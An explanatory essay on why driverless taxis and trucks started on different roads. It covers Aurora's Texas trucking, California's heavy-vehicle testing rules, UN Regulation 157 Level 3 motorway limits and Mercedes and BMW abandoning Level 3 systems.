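Aurora chose to test in Texas because the state has more public road miles than any other, carries over a tenth of the country's long-haul traffic, and has rules that suit automated vehicles, according to Gardner Business Media's *Aurora Aims Big with Autonomous Testing in Texas*. California banned driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until April 2026, partly because of pressure from organised labour, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. So for years California allowed driverless taxis but not driverless trucks, regardless of which was technically harder.

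The new Californian rules still treat trucks more strictly. California DMV requires heavy vehicles to complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one, compared with 50,000 miles at each phase for light vehicles. Even 500,000 miles of testing can catch common faults but not rare, deadly ones, since at the Phoenix rate people driving cars would have only about a one-in-three chance of an injury crash over that distance. Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

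According to Paxton, Aurora had driven 440,000 driverless miles and had ten routes across the southern United States by June 2026. Waymo's taxis covered that distance in about a day. Aurora's first trucks carried an observer at a partner's request, but the company promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the next trucks would run without an observer. Those trucks were on the road by the time of a results announcement (Aurora, 2026) in which Urmson said he expected to have hundreds of driverless trucks operating within the year. The carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500. Aurora has shown that a company can run trucks on freeways without a driver, but 440,000 miles is far too few to show how safe they are.

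### Motorways, but only in traffic jams

European regulators also started with motorways, at low speeds. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for Level 3 systems, whose drivers must be ready to take over. It covers only roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original limit of 60 km/h made such a system primarily a traffic jam assistant. The limit rose to 130 km/h (81 mph) in January 2023.

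So the regulators first allowed driving that was both slow and easy to interpret. By Schoettle's dry-road figures, an automated car needs 26 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 101 metres from 130 km/h. BSI's *Automated lane keeping system* (2023) notes that a system for up to 60 km/h keeps to its lane, while one for up to 130 km/h must also be able to change lanes. This fits what each system needs for a fallback stop, because a car in a traffic jam can stop where it is without much danger, but a car at 130 km/h needs a way to reach the hard shoulder.

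Regulation 157 also divides the work between driver and machine much as the Fitts list would. The system acts by itself if a collision is so close that only hard braking can prevent it. It should hand control back to the driver for events such as roadworks, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and bad weather. Waymo's cars had trouble with several of these on freeways in 2026. The list also includes a load falling from a truck, which shows the limits of the arrangement because the system has to cope with the load until the driver takes over.

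The automated systems that manufacturers sold stayed well below the new limit. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot from 2021 and eventually raised its top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, introduced in 2024, had a top speed of 60 km/h. According to BMWBlog, it didn't work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. Both companies decided in early 2026 to drop these systems from their updated models.

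electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW's replacement for its Level 3 system works hands-free at up to 130 km/h but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The old system drove without human supervision, but only at traffic-jam speed. It cost €6,000, and the replacement should cost about €1,450.

S&P Global (2026) attributes the withdrawals to high cost, weak demand and slow changes in national law. Each country has to adopt the UN rules before its drivers can use systems approved under them, and only a few have done so. S&P Global also cites liability, which passes to the manufacturer at Level 3. Concern about liability partly reflects technical difficulty, since a manufacturer that expected almost no crashes would have little to fear from it. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still pursuing Level 3 and is developing a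 system for up to 81 mph, as well as a driverless robotaxi.

### What the order is evidence of

Market size and law explain much of the difference in where taxi and truck companies started. Taxi customers are mostly in cities and long-haul freight travels on freeways, so taxi companies would tend to start on streets and truck companies on freeways even if both kinds of road were equally hard. The number of companies that chose each one is therefore very weak evidence of which is harder.

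Comparisons within one company are more useful. Waymo's cars could drive on freeways with a human supervisor by 2013, but the company needed about 12 more years to sell freeway trips without one, even though customers wanted them. BMW's two systems show a similar gap, though cost and national law make that comparison less clear. In both cases, freeway speed became much harder to offer once nobody was watching the road. This is evidence against the idea that quick reactions make freeways the natural place to start automated driving.

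A developer might hold back from freeways even if its cars were already much safer there than human drivers, because regulators and courts respond to the crashes its cars cause, and nobody sees the ones they prevent. The order of deployment therefore doesn't show that machines have a smaller lead over human drivers on freeways. Experts have also misjudged the order before. Shladover expected private cars to drive themselves on freeways first, and several truck companies staked their survival on freeways being the easy part.

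Since the November ban, Waymo has gone back to having a specialist behind the wheel on freeways, roughly as it did in 2013. On surface streets, it still provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, Sataua reports.
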